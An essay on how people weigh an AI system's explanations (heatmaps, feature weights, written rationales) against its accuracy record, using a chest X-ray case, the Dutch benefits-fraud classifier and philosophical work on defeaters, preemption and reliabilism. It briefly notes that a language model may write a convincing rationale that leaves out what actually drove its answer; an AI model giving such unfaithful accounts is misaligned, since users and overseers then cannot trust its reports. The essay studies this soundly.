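# Explanations that count against an accurate AI system: how to weigh explanation against track record

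## An accurate system whose explanation counts against its answer

Many AI systems advise people on single cases, such as whether an X-ray shows a disease, whether an applicant will repay a loan, or whether a benefits claim looks fraudulent. The user often can't quickly verify the answer and has to judge it by other evidence, such as the system's track record and its explanation. The track record is the count of the system's past successes and failures on cases whose right answers became known. The explanation is any account the user receives of why the system produced its output.

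*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists five reasons developers attach explanations, including to win acceptance for a system and to reveal its erroneous reasoning so that someone can correct it. These two aims can conflict, because an explanation that can reveal errors will sometimes give the user a reason to doubt the output. This can happen even with a system that is nearly always right.

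Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read chest X-rays, and the system has been right in 95% of past cases. A physician submits a new patient's film, and the system reports pneumonia. It also produces a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that most influenced the output. The heatmap is dark over the lungs and bright over a text marker in the corner of the film, the kind a technician adds to show which side is left. Taken at face value, the heatmap counts against the diagnosis, because a text marker is not a sign of pneumonia.

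The physician has three options. She can accept the report and treat the patient for pneumonia. She can override it, which means rejecting the output and acting on another answer, in this case that the patient has no pneumonia. Or she can check the report by other means, such as studying the film herself, asking a radiologist, or ordering a CT scan.

If she always accepts the system's output, she accepts all of its mistakes, about one case in twenty. Accepting wrong outputs is overreliance. If she overrides the system whenever a heatmap looks odd, she will reject some right answers, which is underreliance. Checking guards against both but takes time and money that the user sometimes doesn't have. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, give the example of recruiters who use HireVue, software that scores recorded job interviews. The recruiters could watch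 the recordings, but they have too little time per candidate, so they go by the score.

### What the different explanations report

How much the physician can infer from a bright corner depends on what a heatmap shows. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, describes a common method called Grad-CAM. It works backwards from the predicted diagnosis to one of the last layers of the network and estimates which regions of the image contributed most to that diagnosis. The result is a coarse map that shows where those regions are but not what in them mattered.

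Feature weights do a similar job for systems that work from a list of facts, such as age, temperature and blood results. Each fact gets a number showing how strongly it supported or opposed the output. One popular method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the case, runs the system on them, and fits a simple linear formula to the answers. Another, SHAP, assigns each fact a share of the prediction, based on its estimated influence across different combinations of facts.

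An explanation can also consist of past cases. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) distinguishes cases that are similar to the present one, such as in lab tests or clinical signs, from contrasting cases where the system's output was different. With either kind, the user has to make the comparison. If the three "most similar" films share only the marker with the new one, the physician has much the same reason for doubt as the heatmap gave her.

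The reasons a language model writes out in prose are the easiest kind of explanation to read but perhaps the hardest to interpret, because they may not be what drove the answer. A faithful explanation correctly describes what led the system to its output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give a wrong answer with a faithful account of how it got there, or a convincing account that leaves out the factors that influenced its answer.

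*Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines explanation more broadly, counting confidence ratings as a form of explanation in medical imaging. They fall outside the sense used here because a confidence rating bears on whether to believe an output but doesn't explain why the system produced it.

### What the doubt is about

If the heatmap is accurate and the marker did drive the report, the physician might still come to doubt any of three different things, which are easy to confuse.

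She might doubt this output and think that the patient does not have pneumonia. If the output is false, she should override it. She might doubt the system's reliability in this kind of case, such as on films with a marker in that corner, while still trusting it on others. If it is unreliable on marked films, she should check this film and others like it. Or she might doubt the whole system, thinking that it has been relying on markers all along and that its good record reflects some accident of the hospital's files. If the whole system is suspect, someone should review it or take it out of use, though this patient may still have pneumonia.

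The step from an odd explanation to a false output is the weakest of the three. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, analyze this step for people who want to contest an automated decision. In their example, a bank's model rejects a loan applicant, and a LIME explanation indicates that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chances, which clashes with common sense. If common sense is right, the model's estimates are wrong somewhere among cases close to hers, but it doesn't follow that they are wrong for her or that she should have been given the loan. They prove similar results for counterfactual explanations (the smallest change to the case that would have flipped the decision) and for Anchors (a set of facts that is enough to fix the decision in nearby cases). Since most models make errors somewhere, such a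 finding is a very weak ground for reversing a particular decision. They don't discuss heatmaps, but I see no reason a heatmap would be stronger evidence.

Freiesleben and colleagues also list the kinds of evidence that would justify a reversal, and the same list can guide checks by other means. The system may have worked from wrong data, such as another patient's film. It may have lacked relevant evidence, such as a CT scan. Or other models, built by the same procedure and just as accurate on past cases, may disagree about this one. If 70% of such models answer "pneumonia" and 30% do not, a model drawn at random from them has at least a 30% chance of misjudging what the film warrants, because one of the two groups must be wrong and the smaller group is 30% of the models.

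Explanations are more useful when the doubt is about a kind of case. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) imagines a model that does no better than chance overall, with an explanation that shows the user which types of case it tends to get right. The explanation doesn't change the model's performance, but it lets the user rely on the model selectively. On this account, to trust an answer she needs to understand the patterns that separate the model's correct cases from its incorrect ones. A heatmap on a marker might be one such pattern, if someone has counted how often the system errs when such a heatmap appears.

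### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Philosophers use the term "defeater" for information that removes or reduces a person's justification for believing something. A rebutting defeater indicates that the belief is false, and an undercutting defeater indicates that the belief's source is unreliable in this case. Korman and Locke (2021) give an example of undercutting. Nysha reads in a book that there are monarch butterflies in Namibia, then learns that the author had no contact with Namibia, direct or indirect, and made things up. She should drop the belief, even though she has learned nothing about butterflies and there may well be monarchs in Namibia.

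Buijsman and Veluwenkamp apply the distinction to automated systems, using the example of a program that labels video clips as showing a cat or a dog. It labels one clip "cat", but a heatmap shows that it gave most weight to pixels of grass. The heatmap undercuts the label, though the label could still be right. If a separate program detected barking in the same clip, that would rebut the label.

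They also give formal definitions, from the philosopher Matthew Kotzen, which help to show how much an undercutting defeater takes away. Let H be the claim that the patient has pneumonia, E the system's report, and D the new information. D rebuts if it lowers the probability of H both alongside the report and on its own:

p(H | E and D) < p(H | E), and p(H | D) < p(H).

D undercuts if it lowers the degree to which E confirms H. Kotzen's preferred measure of that degree is the logarithm of a ratio:

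log [ p(E | H) / p(E | not-H) ].

Suppose the X-ray system reports pneumonia in 95% of patients who have it and 5% of those who don't, a ratio of 19. Now suppose the marker alone drove this report, and that such markers are equally common on films with and without pneumonia. The ratio drops to 1 and its logarithm to 0, so the probability of pneumonia returns to what it was before the system ran, but no lower. A clear CT scan would push it below that starting point. In most real cases, the heatmap will weaken the report without cancelling it.

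A user who overrides the system needs another answer to act on, and an undercutting defeater doesn't supply one. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp concede that a user who has only undercutting defeaters may have no clear right answer. A heatmap on the marker is therefore a reason to check but not yet to override, unless the physician already had good reason to think the patient didn't have pneumonia.

Their main case is the Dutch tax agency's risk classifier. In 2013 the agency added an algorithm to its checks on benefits applications. The algorithm gave each application a risk score and labelled some as potentially fraudulent, and an official decided whether to investigate. Management had deliberately given the officials as little information as possible, so at that stage they saw only whether the system had labelled an application suspicious, with no explanation and nothing to compare it with. The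 algorithm wrongly flagged many people with dual nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the use of dual nationality in these models unlawful and discriminatory, and the affair contributed significantly to the cabinet's resignation in 2021.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp ask what information the officials should have had. The agency had introduced the system after a fraud in which Bulgarian criminals registered people at fake Dutch addresses, but the criminals later changed their methods. A list of feature weights with Bulgarian nationality near the top, plus a note that the old pattern no longer held, would have undercut the label. Records showing that the applicant had lived at the stated address and paid taxes for years would have rebutted it. The rebutting evidence comes from outside the classifier, while the explanation bears on whether to trust it.

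They propose testing whether changing only the applicant's nationality would flip the label, and they count a flip as a rebutting defeater. By their own definition it looks more like an undercutting defeater, because it shows that nationality drove the label but gives no evidence that the applicant is honest. They grant that a biased output isn't automatically more likely to be false, but reply that nationality does not cause fraud, so a system that depends on it is plausibly less accurate. That reply supports doubting the system, but it doesn't clear the applicant of fraud.

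### Why neither side wins by default

In the X-ray case, the strange picture can still count against the answer because the system's 95% accuracy is an average. Suppose that of 1,000 past films, 900 were ordinary and 100 had a marker like this one. If the system was right on 873 of the ordinary films and 77 of the marked ones, it was right 95% of the time overall but wrong on nearly a quarter of the marked films. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp argue that a sense of overall reliability offers little help in deciding whether a system is correct in an individual case. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) goes further and holds that deferring to an AI becomes irrational if the system fails to accommodate defeaters that a competent human recognises.

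Treating reliance on the marker as decisive is no safer, because the heatmap may misrepresent the system or change from one run to the next. Even if the heatmap is accurate, the physician may misread it. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, discusses what critics call the interpretability gap: a heatmap does not show what about a bright area mattered, so the clinician supplies the reason, probably whatever she would have found important herself. The usual worry is that this makes a heatmap on the lungs too reassuring. It can presumably have the opposite effect too, if the physician assumes the letter mattered when it was the exposure of the film's edge.

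Such misreadings can do harm. Martens and colleagues imagine a judge whose system predicts a low risk of reoffending and lists unstable employment, lack of community support and a criminal record as the most important features. The judge reads the list as evidence against the defendant and rejects a plea agreement, despite the low-risk prediction. In another of their examples, a credit officer can't make sense of a list of 20 SHAP values and so ignores a model that would have substantially improved the bank's lending.

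There is also some direct evidence that bad-looking heatmaps accompany right answers. *PulmoX-Net* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a chest X-ray classifier that was right on 89% of its test images. Clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from correctly classified films and saw attention driven by visible artifacts, meaning things in the image that are not anatomy, in 9 of them. A physician who overrode every such output would have rejected nine right answers in that sample. The review left out the misclassified films, so we don't know how many wrong answers she would have caught. The images came from a single public dataset, so the 9% may not carry over to other hospitals.

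The physician must first decide whether an explanation should count at all against a source this reliable. If it should, she needs to know how accurate the system has been on films like this one, whether the heatmap correctly shows what the system relied on, and whether reliance on the marker is a sign of error or an unfamiliar but sound reason. She can combine the explanation with the record only after she has settled these questions. Other questions remain about how well people do this, how to test a rule for overrides, and what to do when no usable record exists.

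## Deciding whether the explanation should count at all

The physician could ignore the heatmap. The system has been right on 95% of past films, she is probably right less often, and one strange heatmap doesn't change either rate. Several philosophers have argued that a good record is enough to justify believing a system's outputs, even when the system is a "black box" whose inner workings nobody can follow.

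### The case for relying on the record

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it came from a reliable process, meaning one that yields mostly true beliefs. A person with good eyesight is justified in believing that there is a cup on the table, even if she knows nothing about retinas. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) applies this view to algorithms. He defines a person as justified in believing an output if and only if it came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. On the rival view, which he calls transparency, someone must show the path from input to output, and the user must have reasons to think that the algorithm actually took that path.

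Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend this "computational reliabilism" for medicine. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in trusting a dose because the system is reliable, even though they can't follow the calculation. The evidence of reliability comes from four kinds of indicator:

- Verification and validation, which compare the system's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
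- Robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor idealisation.
- The history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, which draws on experience with designing, coding and running algorithms.
- Expert knowledge, meaning the judgement of specialists in the field.

A count of right and wrong answers is therefore only part of what makes a system reliable on this view.

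Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't do what people want them to do. The program that draws a heatmap is usually opaque too. It may ignore variables that mattered or group things in a biased way, and the user has only an attractive picture and an unjustified belief that it shows how the system works. She would need an explanation of the heatmap program before she could rely on the picture.

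This is a good reason to be cautious about the heatmap, but it doesn't show that she should ignore it. If reliability can justify trust in an opaque diagnostic system, it can also justify trust in an opaque explainer, provided someone has tested the explainer.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, attributes another argument to A. J. London, though he rejects its conclusion. Doctors have often had no theory of why their treatments work, so it seems odd to hold AI systems to a higher standard. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, though how it works is still uncertain.

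Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was false. If a hospital picks a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, some patients will go undiagnosed.

Krishnan, another critic whom Buijsman discusses, considers three reasons for requiring interpretable systems. The first is that decision-makers need a justification for what they believe, and she replies, as a reliabilist would, that a reliable system provides one. The second is the need to detect discrimination, which she thinks people can do by comparing outcomes across groups. The third is the need to reconcile an output with a conflicting human judgement. She suggests that users can do this without an interpretable system if they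 know which features the system considered. Knowing the features still gives them a little information about the basis of the output, and that information matters for the physician.

A 2025 exchange in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* raised the same issue as a question about trust. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, grants that some kinds of trust plausibly require explainability, but argues that the kinds appropriate for AI don't. In a radio interview, ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), he compares trusting a friend to look after your cat with relying on an alien device that recommends recipes. You may expect the friend to feel a moral obligation to look after the cat, and it isn't clear that an AI system could feel one. But if you discover over time that the device is very good at matching your tastes, Baron thinks you can rely on it even if nobody could explain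 it, even in principle. Knowing that someone could explain it would only make relying on it easier.

Fan replied that such systems are not appropriate objects of trust because they are opaque. Robertson (2025) answered in *AI, Trust and Reliability* that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. As Robertson describes it, Baron's claim depends on whether past successes are a good guide to the present case.

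### A missing explanation and an unfavourable one

These arguments mostly concern users who have no explanation. The physician does have one, and it is unfavourable.

A doctor who doesn't know how aspirin relieves pain can still rely on the trials. But if she learns that nurses in those trials gave the aspirin group a second painkiller, the results support aspirin less strongly, even though she still can't explain how it works. Likewise, if the owner of the alien device discovers that it has been copying the menus of a neighbour with similar tastes, who has just moved away, he has less reason to expect good recipes next week, however good the past ones were. So a user who needs no explanation to rely on a system may still have to consider one that counts against it. Many reliabilists accept something like this, and add that a reliably formed belief is justified only if the believer has no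 good reason to doubt it.

Durán discusses a system that he thinks nobody should believe, despite its high accuracy. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photographs to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from their faces. Its accuracy was about 95%. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photographs.

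Durán still counts the classifier as unreliable. Criminality is socially constructed and depends on laws and social conditions, and he argues that facial traits alone give no justification for believing that someone is a criminal. He takes reliability to be a propensity to produce true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, and "not merely a matter of track record".

To reach this conclusion, Durán needs to know what the classifier bases its answers on, such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth. That is obvious from the design, because the classifier's only input is faces. With a chest X-ray system it isn't obvious, and a heatmap is one way to find out. If the system relied on a text marker, the physician can object, much as Durán does, that nothing in medicine connects the marker with pneumonia. But his objection applies to the whole classifier, while she has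 one odd heatmap from a system that may work properly on most films.

Durán and Jongsma also accept transparency as an indicator of reliability. They call it necessary but not sufficient, which seems to conflict with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require it. Whether or not transparency is necessary, the physician can treat an explanation as evidence about how reliable the system is, and she doesn't have to choose between the explanation and the track record.

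### Replacing the user's own reasons

Preemption is a more demanding view. It holds that an authority's verdict replaces the user's own reasons on the question, so that she shouldn't weigh them at all. Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski defended it for human authorities. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange formulates a version for AI systems in order to criticise it. The main support for preemption is the track-record argument:

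1. The authority is right more often than the user on questions of this kind.
2. If the user always adopts its verdict, she will be right as often as it is.
3. If she weighs its verdict against her own reasons, she will sometimes reject it, and in those cases it is more likely to be right than she is.
4. So weighing will make her less accurate, and she should set her own reasons aside.

Suppose the physician and the system have each judged the same 1,000 films as pneumonia or no pneumonia. Both were right on 820, only the system was right on 130, only the physician was right on 30, and both were wrong on 20. The system's accuracy is 95% and hers is 85%. They disagreed on 160 films. If she had overridden the system on half of these, chosen at random, she would have rejected about 65 right answers and corrected about 15 wrong ones. Her accuracy would have been about 90%, which is better than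 working alone but worse than always deferring to the system.

Step 3 is the weak one, because it assumes that the cases in which she rejects the verdict are no different from other disagreements. Suppose she had overridden the system only 30 times, and it was wrong in 20 of those cases. She would have corrected 20 errors and introduced 10, for an accuracy of 96%. The argument therefore works against users who can't tell when the system is likely to be wrong, but it can't show that nobody can tell, and an explanation might help users do so.

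The main alternative to preemption is the total evidence view, which Jennifer Lackey and Christoph Jäger have defended. It treats the authority's verdict as a strong reason to add to the user's own. One argument for it is that authorities may lack evidence that a layperson has. Lackey adds that people in a corrupt community may be unable to recognise a bad authority if they have set aside the reasons that would expose it. Jäger and others object that preemption detaches a belief from the person's own grounds for it.

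Lange thinks AI makes all of these problems worse. A strong record encourages users to assume that the system has already taken their reasons into account. AI systems also lack the signs of failure that people often show, such as hesitation and self-doubt. A physician can often hear that a colleague is guessing, but when a system reports every diagnosis in the same tone, an odd explanation may be the closest thing the physician gets to a sign of hesitation.

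Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be an authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack, so high accuracy doesn't oblige people to rely on them. On this account, the expert and authority can only be a hybrid of a system and a person who has properly made it part of her own work. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) respond to a similar argument by Boisseau, claiming that a system can be a source of authority and trust without being an expert. This dispute matters less for the physician than it might seem, because the track-record argument depends only on the relative accuracy of the two parties and, if it works, applies to a thermometer as well as to a consultant.

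### What an accuracy-first model adds

Lange also points to a model by Bokros based on accuracy-first epistemology, which judges ways of forming beliefs by how close they bring a person to the truth. Beliefs come in degrees, from 0 for certainty that a claim is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. On this approach, preemption and total evidence, as usually stated, each leave out something that matters, as a small calculation shows.

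Suppose the X-ray system attaches a probability to each report, and 90% of the patients it scores at 0.9 do have pneumonia. Let the penalty for a degree of belief be its squared distance from the truth. If the physician adopts 0.9, her expected penalty is

0.9 × (0.1)² + 0.1 × (0.9)² = 0.09.

If her own reading of the film suggested 0.5 and adds nothing to what the system has taken into account, splitting the difference at 0.7 is a mistake. Her expected penalty rises to

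0.9 × (0.3)² + 0.1 × (0.7)² = 0.13.

Preemption gives the right advice here. But suppose she also has a clear CT scan that the system never saw, and only 30% of patients with that score and a clear scan have pneumonia. Preemption would then be a serious mistake, because staying at 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.57, compared with 0.21 for moving to 0.3.

The same test applies to the heatmap. With H for pneumonia, E for the system's report and D for the heatmap, it should change her degree of belief if

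p(H | E and D) ≠ p(H | E).

The heatmap matters only if, among films with this report, pneumonia is either more common or less common when the heatmap looks like this one. If pneumonia is equally common either way, she can ignore the heatmap, however strange it looks. If it is less common, the heatmap should count, no matter how good the system's overall record is. Nobody can tell which is true from the 95% figure alone.

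### Does preemption exclude the explanation?

Preemption excludes only the physician's own reasons for or against the claim that the patient has pneumonia, such as her impression that the lungs look clear. It doesn't exclude the fact that the system relied on a text marker, because that fact bears on whether the system is a good source for this film. So although a strict defender of preemption might still tell her not to look at the heatmap, the view itself doesn't rule out using what she learns from it about the system.

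Constantin and Grundmann's version of preemption makes this distinction easier to draw. They treat preemption as a case of defeat, where the defeater is the news that a much better judge has considered the question. This news gives the user a reason to distrust her own reasoning, so her reasons no longer justify a belief. Lange notes that they call this defeat source-sensitive because it concerns the credibility of the source of a person's evidence.

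If preemption works like this, it depends on the authority being the better judge in this case. A heatmap that gives the physician good grounds for doubting that the AI is the better judge removes the basis for preemption. If she had already read the film and judged the lungs to be clear, she can now give that judgement some weight in deciding what to do.

A preemptionist could object that she needs medical knowledge to decide that the heatmap is odd, and that the system is supposed to be more reliable than she is on medical matters. If it outperforms her at recognising pneumonia, it may also outperform her at recognising what is relevant to pneumonia. This objection is stronger when the bright area is over a part of the lung where she wouldn't have looked, because her doubt then rests on her own views about the signs of pneumonia, and preemption arguably excludes it. The objection is weaker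 for the text marker, because her doubt rests on knowing that technicians place markers on films, and someone who had never learned to read an X-ray could raise the same doubt.

The same distinction applies to written rationales. A rationale might describe a shadow in the left lung and then conclude that the right lung is infected. Any careful reader can see that contradiction without being as good at radiology as the system. But if the rationale describes a faint shadow that the physician can't see, she may be wrong. A rough test is whether she would still have her doubt if she set aside her own opinion on the diagnosis. If she would, preemption gives her no reason to ignore the doubt.

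### Which of Lange's conditions an explanation can meet

Lange proposes a rule for applying the total evidence view. The user should defer to a recognised AI authority unless one of four conditions holds, in which case she should withhold or revisit her deference:

- Domain mismatch: the question lies outside the domain for which someone has validated the system.
- Undermined reliability: evidence suggests that the system is systematically biased or makes recurring errors.
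- Conflicting authority: a comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- Novel evidence: the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

When none of the conditions holds, this rule and preemption give the same instruction, though Lange presents the rule as an alternative. They differ in practice only when a condition holds, so it matters which conditions an explanation can meet.

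Undermined reliability fits this case most naturally, since a heatmap that highlights a marker may be a sign of systematic bias. But the condition concerns a pattern, and the physician has one case. Her heatmap becomes much stronger evidence if colleagues have seen the same thing on other films, especially films where the diagnosis was wrong. Without such reports, it is a reason to check for a pattern.

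Explanations can also help with novel evidence, although they usually don't supply the evidence themselves. Suppose the physician knows that her patient inhaled smoke in a house fire the day before, which could account for shadows on the film. If an explanation of the output shows that the system only had the image, she knows that it couldn't have considered the fire. Krishnan's suggestion about knowing which features the system considered is useful here. A list of feature weights needs more care, because if "smoke exposure" appears with a weight near zero, the system had the information and may have been right to give it little importance.

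Users should normally learn about a domain mismatch from the documentation, which ought to state where the system has been tested. Sometimes an explanation reveals a mismatch that the documentation didn't make obvious. For example, a rationale that discusses the risks for an elderly patient when the patient is six years old suggests that the system has the wrong record or is treating a child as an adult.

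Serving as a conflicting authority is the hardest condition for an explanation to meet. Grad-CAM and LIME don't produce diagnoses, so they can't conflict with one. At most, a rationale might cite a clinical guideline that turns out to recommend the opposite, but then the guideline is the conflicting authority and the rationale only led the physician to it.

The rule leaves open how strong the evidence has to be. If any odd heatmap were enough to "suggest" bias, a physician could withhold deference from many right answers, but if she needed proof, she would almost never have it in time. When she can't yet tell whether a condition holds, she can withhold deference by checking the film instead of overriding the system.

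Lange thinks few current AI systems would easily qualify as authorities under this account. A system would need to be consistently accurate in its domain, undergo ongoing reliability checks, and give users the means to detect when one of the conditions arises. A hospital that hid every unfavourable explanation so that physicians would follow the system would remove one of those means.

### From an accurate system to accurate decisions

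A justified belief doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some physicians would give antibiotics as soon as the predicted risk rises. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups can accept the prediction. Durán and Jongsma conclude that physicians shouldn't follow even a reliable system blindly. Similarly, in the X-ray case, a doubt too small to change the physician's diagnosis may still justify an easy check.

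Buijsman raises a different problem with letting accuracy decide. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, so the system's accuracy doesn't determine how accurate the decisions are. Suppose the X-ray system gives 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones. If physicians accept 90% of the right answers and correct half of the wrong ones, they make 855 + 25 = 880 right decisions, which is 88% accuracy with a system that is 95% accurate. Buijsman cites experiments in which people with accurate AI support did no better than people without it, or did worse.

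He thinks good explanations would probably help, since they make outputs easier to check, though he admits the evidence is limited. Explanations also help people correct mistakes later. People can contest the reasoning behind a decision only if they know what it was, and developers can make more targeted repairs if they know why a system failed.

His argument is about whether it is right to use opaque systems in high-risk settings. He does not claim that a justified belief requires an explanation, so he and Durán could both be right. He also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these difficulties, concern for outcomes gives no reason to prefer a less accurate system that people can explain.

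Buijsman's point doesn't automatically favour letting the explanation count, either. In the example above, the physicians overrode 95 right answers and corrected only 25 wrong ones. If odd heatmaps had prompted those overrides, hiding the heatmaps would have improved their decisions. Accuracy still matters on his argument, but the relevant accuracy is that of the physicians and the system together, under whatever practice they follow.

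He proposes not giving people the job of approving or rejecting outputs. One system for sepsis suggests which tests to run, and clinicians make the diagnosis from the results. In a Swedish breast-screening study, a radiologist and an AI system read each mammogram independently, and a concern from either led to further examination. A health insurer lets a system approve claims with high scores, while an employee examines the rest without AI assistance. In each case, people can explain the important decision without referring to the system's inner workings. A physician could adopt part of the screening study's method by writing down her own reading of the film before she opens the system's report.

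### Asking for a justification instead

Some ethicists argue that users have been asking for the wrong kind of account. An explanation describes how the system reached its answer, but users need a justification, which describes what makes the answer right, and the two can differ.

In a hypothetical case, a man with late-stage cancer centres his life on meals with his family and community. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but the side effects would take away his enjoyment of food. His doctor leans towards chemotherapy. A decision-support system recommends palliative care, and an explanation shows that his ethnicity influenced the recommendation. This looks like bias, so he and his doctor might reject the advice. But the advice is right, because ethnicity happened to correlate with things that did matter, such as his attitude to food and his susceptibility to side effects. A justification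 would have drawn their attention to the importance of meals in his life.

The example is a good warning against treating every suspicious factor as a sign of error. It is less helpful as a guide to action, because readers are told that the advice is right, while the doctor and patient have to find that out. To them, the reliance on ethnicity could equally be a crude generalisation that doesn't fit the patient. They can find out by talking about what he values, and the suspicious explanation may prompt that conversation.

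Justifications can also count against an output. Defenders of this approach compare a system that is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons with one that is right 80% of the time and justifies each answer. When the two disagree, the user should normally follow the more accurate one. But if the other system's justification identifies a genuine and decisive reason why the more accurate system is wrong in this case, she should reject that system's answer, since this could be one of the 1% of cases it gets wrong.

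The defenders also argue that any attempt to justify a wrong answer must contain a mistake of fact or reasoning, so an expert who finds the mistake has a clue that the answer is wrong. But a language model can also give a bad argument for a right diagnosis, so a flawed justification is only informative if such flaws are more common when the answer is wrong. The defenders acknowledge that fluent justifications can also persuade people of falsehoods.

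Justifications do have one practical advantage, which is that a user deciding whether to take an account seriously may be able to check them. If a justification depends on this patient caring more about shared meals than about a longer life, his doctor can ask him. But a physician can't confirm that a text marker drove the diagnosis by examining the patient, because that claim is about the system.

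## Reading the track record for the case at hand

The physician knows that the system has been right in 95% of past cases. How much weight this evidence deserves against an odd heatmap depends on where the figure came from. A figure from 100 easy films, scored two years ago against one radiologist's opinion, should reassure her much less than one from last month's patients, scored against their CT scans.

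### How many cases the figure rests on

Suppose the system was right on 95 of 100 test films. Another 100 films from the same hospital would probably have given a slightly different count. Statisticians allow for this with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. For 95 right out of 100, the interval runs from roughly 89% to 98%, so the system might err on as many as one film in nine or as few as one in fifty. For 950 right out of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 93.5% to 96%.

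A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. A system that has made no errors in n cases could still have an error rate as high as about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 cases. A system with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 cases without an error, so a clean run of that length only just rules out that rate.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent and representative of those the system will be used on. Ten films of one patient provide less evidence than ten films of ten patients, and a larger sample doesn't help if the patients are unrepresentative.

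### Which past cases are like this one

A system that is right on 95% of all cases may be right on only 60% of some subgroup. If the subgroup makes up 5% of cases, accuracy on the rest only has to be about 97%:

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 97% ≈ 95%.

In 1,000 cases, that means 20 errors among the 50 in the subgroup and about 30 among the other 950. A physician whose patient belongs to the subgroup faces a 40% risk of error rather than the overall 5%. The system could even be wrong on all 50 and still score 95% overall. A small test can easily miss the problem. A sample of 100 films would contain about five from the subgroup, and the system would have an 8% chance of getting all five right.

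Gaps of this size do occur. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, cites tests of programs that classify gender from photographs of faces. Accuracy was around 99% for white men and as low as 65% for the group with the worst results.

One remedy is to look up the system's accuracy on cases like the present one, but this requires choosing which similarities count, since every case resembles others in many ways. The chosen set of past cases is called the reference class, and the system's accuracy differs from one class to another. Philosophers face the same difficulty in reliabilism, where they call it the generality problem.

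In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) imagine that Smith looks out of a window and comes to believe there is a maple tree nearby. She formed this belief by using her eyes, which is fairly reliable in general, by recognising a maple from its leaves, which is more reliable, and by identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (here a pane of glass), which is usually very unreliable. Reliabilists have to decide which of these descriptions counts before they can say whether her belief is justified.

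The pneumonia report also fits many descriptions. It is an output of this system, an output on a film with a marker, and perhaps an output for a patient over 70. In the earlier example, the system was right on 97% of ordinary films and 77% of marked ones.

Conee and Feldman set three requirements for a solution. It must choose the relevant type of process by a general principle rather than case by case, its verdicts must be plausible, and it must not bring in another standard, such as whether the person had good evidence. They look for such a principle in common sense, in science and in the context of the discussion, and conclude that the prospects are "worse than bleak".

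James Beebe proposed a statistical solution that takes account of every factor relevant to how often the process succeeds. *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013) proves that this approach either gives no determinate answer or makes reliability the same as truth, so that every true belief counts as reliably formed. Narrowing can go too far. The class of films exactly like the physician's contains only one film, on which the system's accuracy is either 100% or 0%, and she doesn't know which.

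She needs a class of films that is informative about her patient, but she doesn't need a theory of justification. Narrowing the class can reveal differences that a broad class hides, but it leaves fewer films to judge from. With 77 right out of 100 marked films, the interval for the system's accuracy is about 68% to 84%, clearly worse than on ordinary films. If ten of those films came from patients over 70 and the system was right on eight, the interval for that group is about 49% to 94%, which is so wide that it is almost no help.

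Requiring a principle is also good statistical practice, because people who search for a bad subgroup will usually find one. Suppose a system is 95% accurate on every kind of film, and someone divides its record into 20 groups of 20 films. The chance that at least one group contains three or more errors, for an apparent accuracy of 85% or less, is about 79%. The physician should therefore have a reason for choosing a class before she sees how the system did on it. The heatmap gives her a reason to choose films with a marker.

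Working within reliabilism, Buijsman argues that reliability should be measured over a range of cases with similar inputs and similar outputs, rather than over all possible inputs. Almost any machine learning system is unreliable over all possible inputs, yet people can surely form justified beliefs by using such systems in ordinary conditions. One image classifier, for example, recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified 97% of possible poses, and labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough.

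For inputs, he suggests a distance measure. In one version, designed for data such as loan applications, the distance between two applicants x and y is

d(x, y) = Σₖ |xₖ − yₖ| / MADₖ,

where k runs over items such as age and income, and MADₖ is a measure of how much item k usually varies. Dividing by it makes a gap of 20 years in age count for more than a gap of 20 dollars in income. This would work less well on the pixels of an X-ray. Two films could be far apart because one is darker, or close together even though only one has a marker, and the marker might be what matters to the system.

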